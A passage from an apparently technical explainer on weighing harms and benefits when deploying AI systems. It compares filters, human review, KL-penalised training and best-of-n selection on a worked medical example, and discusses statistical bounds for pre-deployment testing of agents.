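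When magnitudes are unavailable or clearly wrong, the developer can add a safeguard or rely less on the scores. The table compares several options for the medical question under two assumptions. A filter blocks 95% of dangerous answers and 2% of safe ones, and replaces each blocked answer with a refusal worth 0. A reviewer catches 90% of dangerous answers and replaces them with B.

| Approach | Probability of D | Average intended utility | Main cost |
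|---|---|---|---|
| Training with λ = 5 | 2.9% | 6.6 | None added |
| Less optimisation, λ = 10 | 5.6% | 3.8 | Smaller improvement |
| λ = 5 with a filter | 0.14% | 8.9 | Refuses 2% of safe answers |
| λ = 5 with human review | 0.29% | 9.1 | One review per answer |
| Best-of-4 without training | 0.01% | 9.6 | Four responses per question |

Less optimisation makes the result worse here because the reference policy already gives D 10% of the time. A stronger KL penalty limits new harm but also preserves any harm already in the reference policy, so it is a good safeguard only when that policy is acceptable. Best-of-4 would lose its advantage if the reward model ranked D above B or A.

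A hard constraint doesn't remove the need to judge magnitudes, because the filter has to block answers above some probability of danger. If B is worth 9, a refusal 0 and D −90, the right threshold is a 9% chance of danger. A developer who chooses a different threshold is implicitly choosing a different ratio between the value of B and the harm of D.

Refusals can also be more harmful than they are in this example. Wu and colleagues found that AI systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A filter that only checks for dangerous statements would miss these omissions.

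### Letting an agent take risky actions

An agent acts in several steps and may take irreversible actions. It also chooses between gambles, so the developer should check the possible regret using the 2e bound, where e is the largest error after rescaling. The learned scores in the example fail this check under any reasonable limit on regret.

An agent with correct utilities can still choose badly if it misjudges probabilities. Suppose it estimates that an attempt at a full answer will succeed 99.5% of the time, but the true rate is 98%. It will make the attempt when it should give B, and lose 1 unit on average. The attempt is worth making only if it fails less than 1% of the time, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts without a failure.

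Developers often test an agent, fix what went wrong and test again, which makes the 3/n rule unreliable. If a developer keeps testing until there are 300 clean trials in a row, an agent whose failure rate stays at 1% will eventually pass, after about 1,900 trials on average.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, propose an upper limit on the probability that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method imagines someone betting that this probability is below some value u. The stake grows slightly after each trial without a new kind of failure and shrinks when one occurs. If the probability is actually u or higher, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. A gain that large is therefore evidence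 that the probability is below u.

On records of real coding agents, this gave tighter limits than a standard estimator corrected for repeated checking. But the limit covers only new kinds of failure, so the developer must fix the known ones or measure them separately. A fix that changes the agent's other behaviour may also make earlier trials unrepresentative. The limit also doesn't reflect how severe a failure would be. A 0.1% chance of a new failure means an expected loss of about 0.1 if the failure causes a loss of 99, and 10 if it causes a loss of 10,000.

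Deliberate attacks can provide evidence faster than ordinary trials. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Such a campaign is nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. Ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence, if the unsafe failure rate were 0.1% and the safe rate half that. However, the campaign's success rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure them on systems already known to be safe or unsafe. If an attacker makes a hundred attempts and learns from each one, they count as a single trial.

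When the magnitudes are unknown, the safest option is to forbid actions that could cause serious harm. In the medical example, always giving B loses at most 1 unit per question, even if every attempt at a full answer would have succeeded. The loss is larger when the agent can't do its job without the forbidden action. Limiting optimisation, for instance by letting the agent choose among four plans instead of 100, reduces its chance of finding one that the objective greatly overrates, but the best of four plans will usually be less useful than the best of 100.

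Human approval allows more freedom, but each review takes time. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 99 and the reviewer catches 90% of such cases, a review prevents an average loss of about 0.09, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer's time is worth less than that. The developer can measure the catch rate by including some actions known to be dangerous among those reviewed.

Reviewers may also make poor use of an AI system's advice. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI help than without it, but they left out many of the system's appropriate recommendations and still scored below leading models alone. The study doesn't show how often the physicians would catch a dangerous action by an agent, because they were writing plans rather than approving actions. It does suggest that developers should test the reviewer and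 the agent together before relying on approval as a safeguard.
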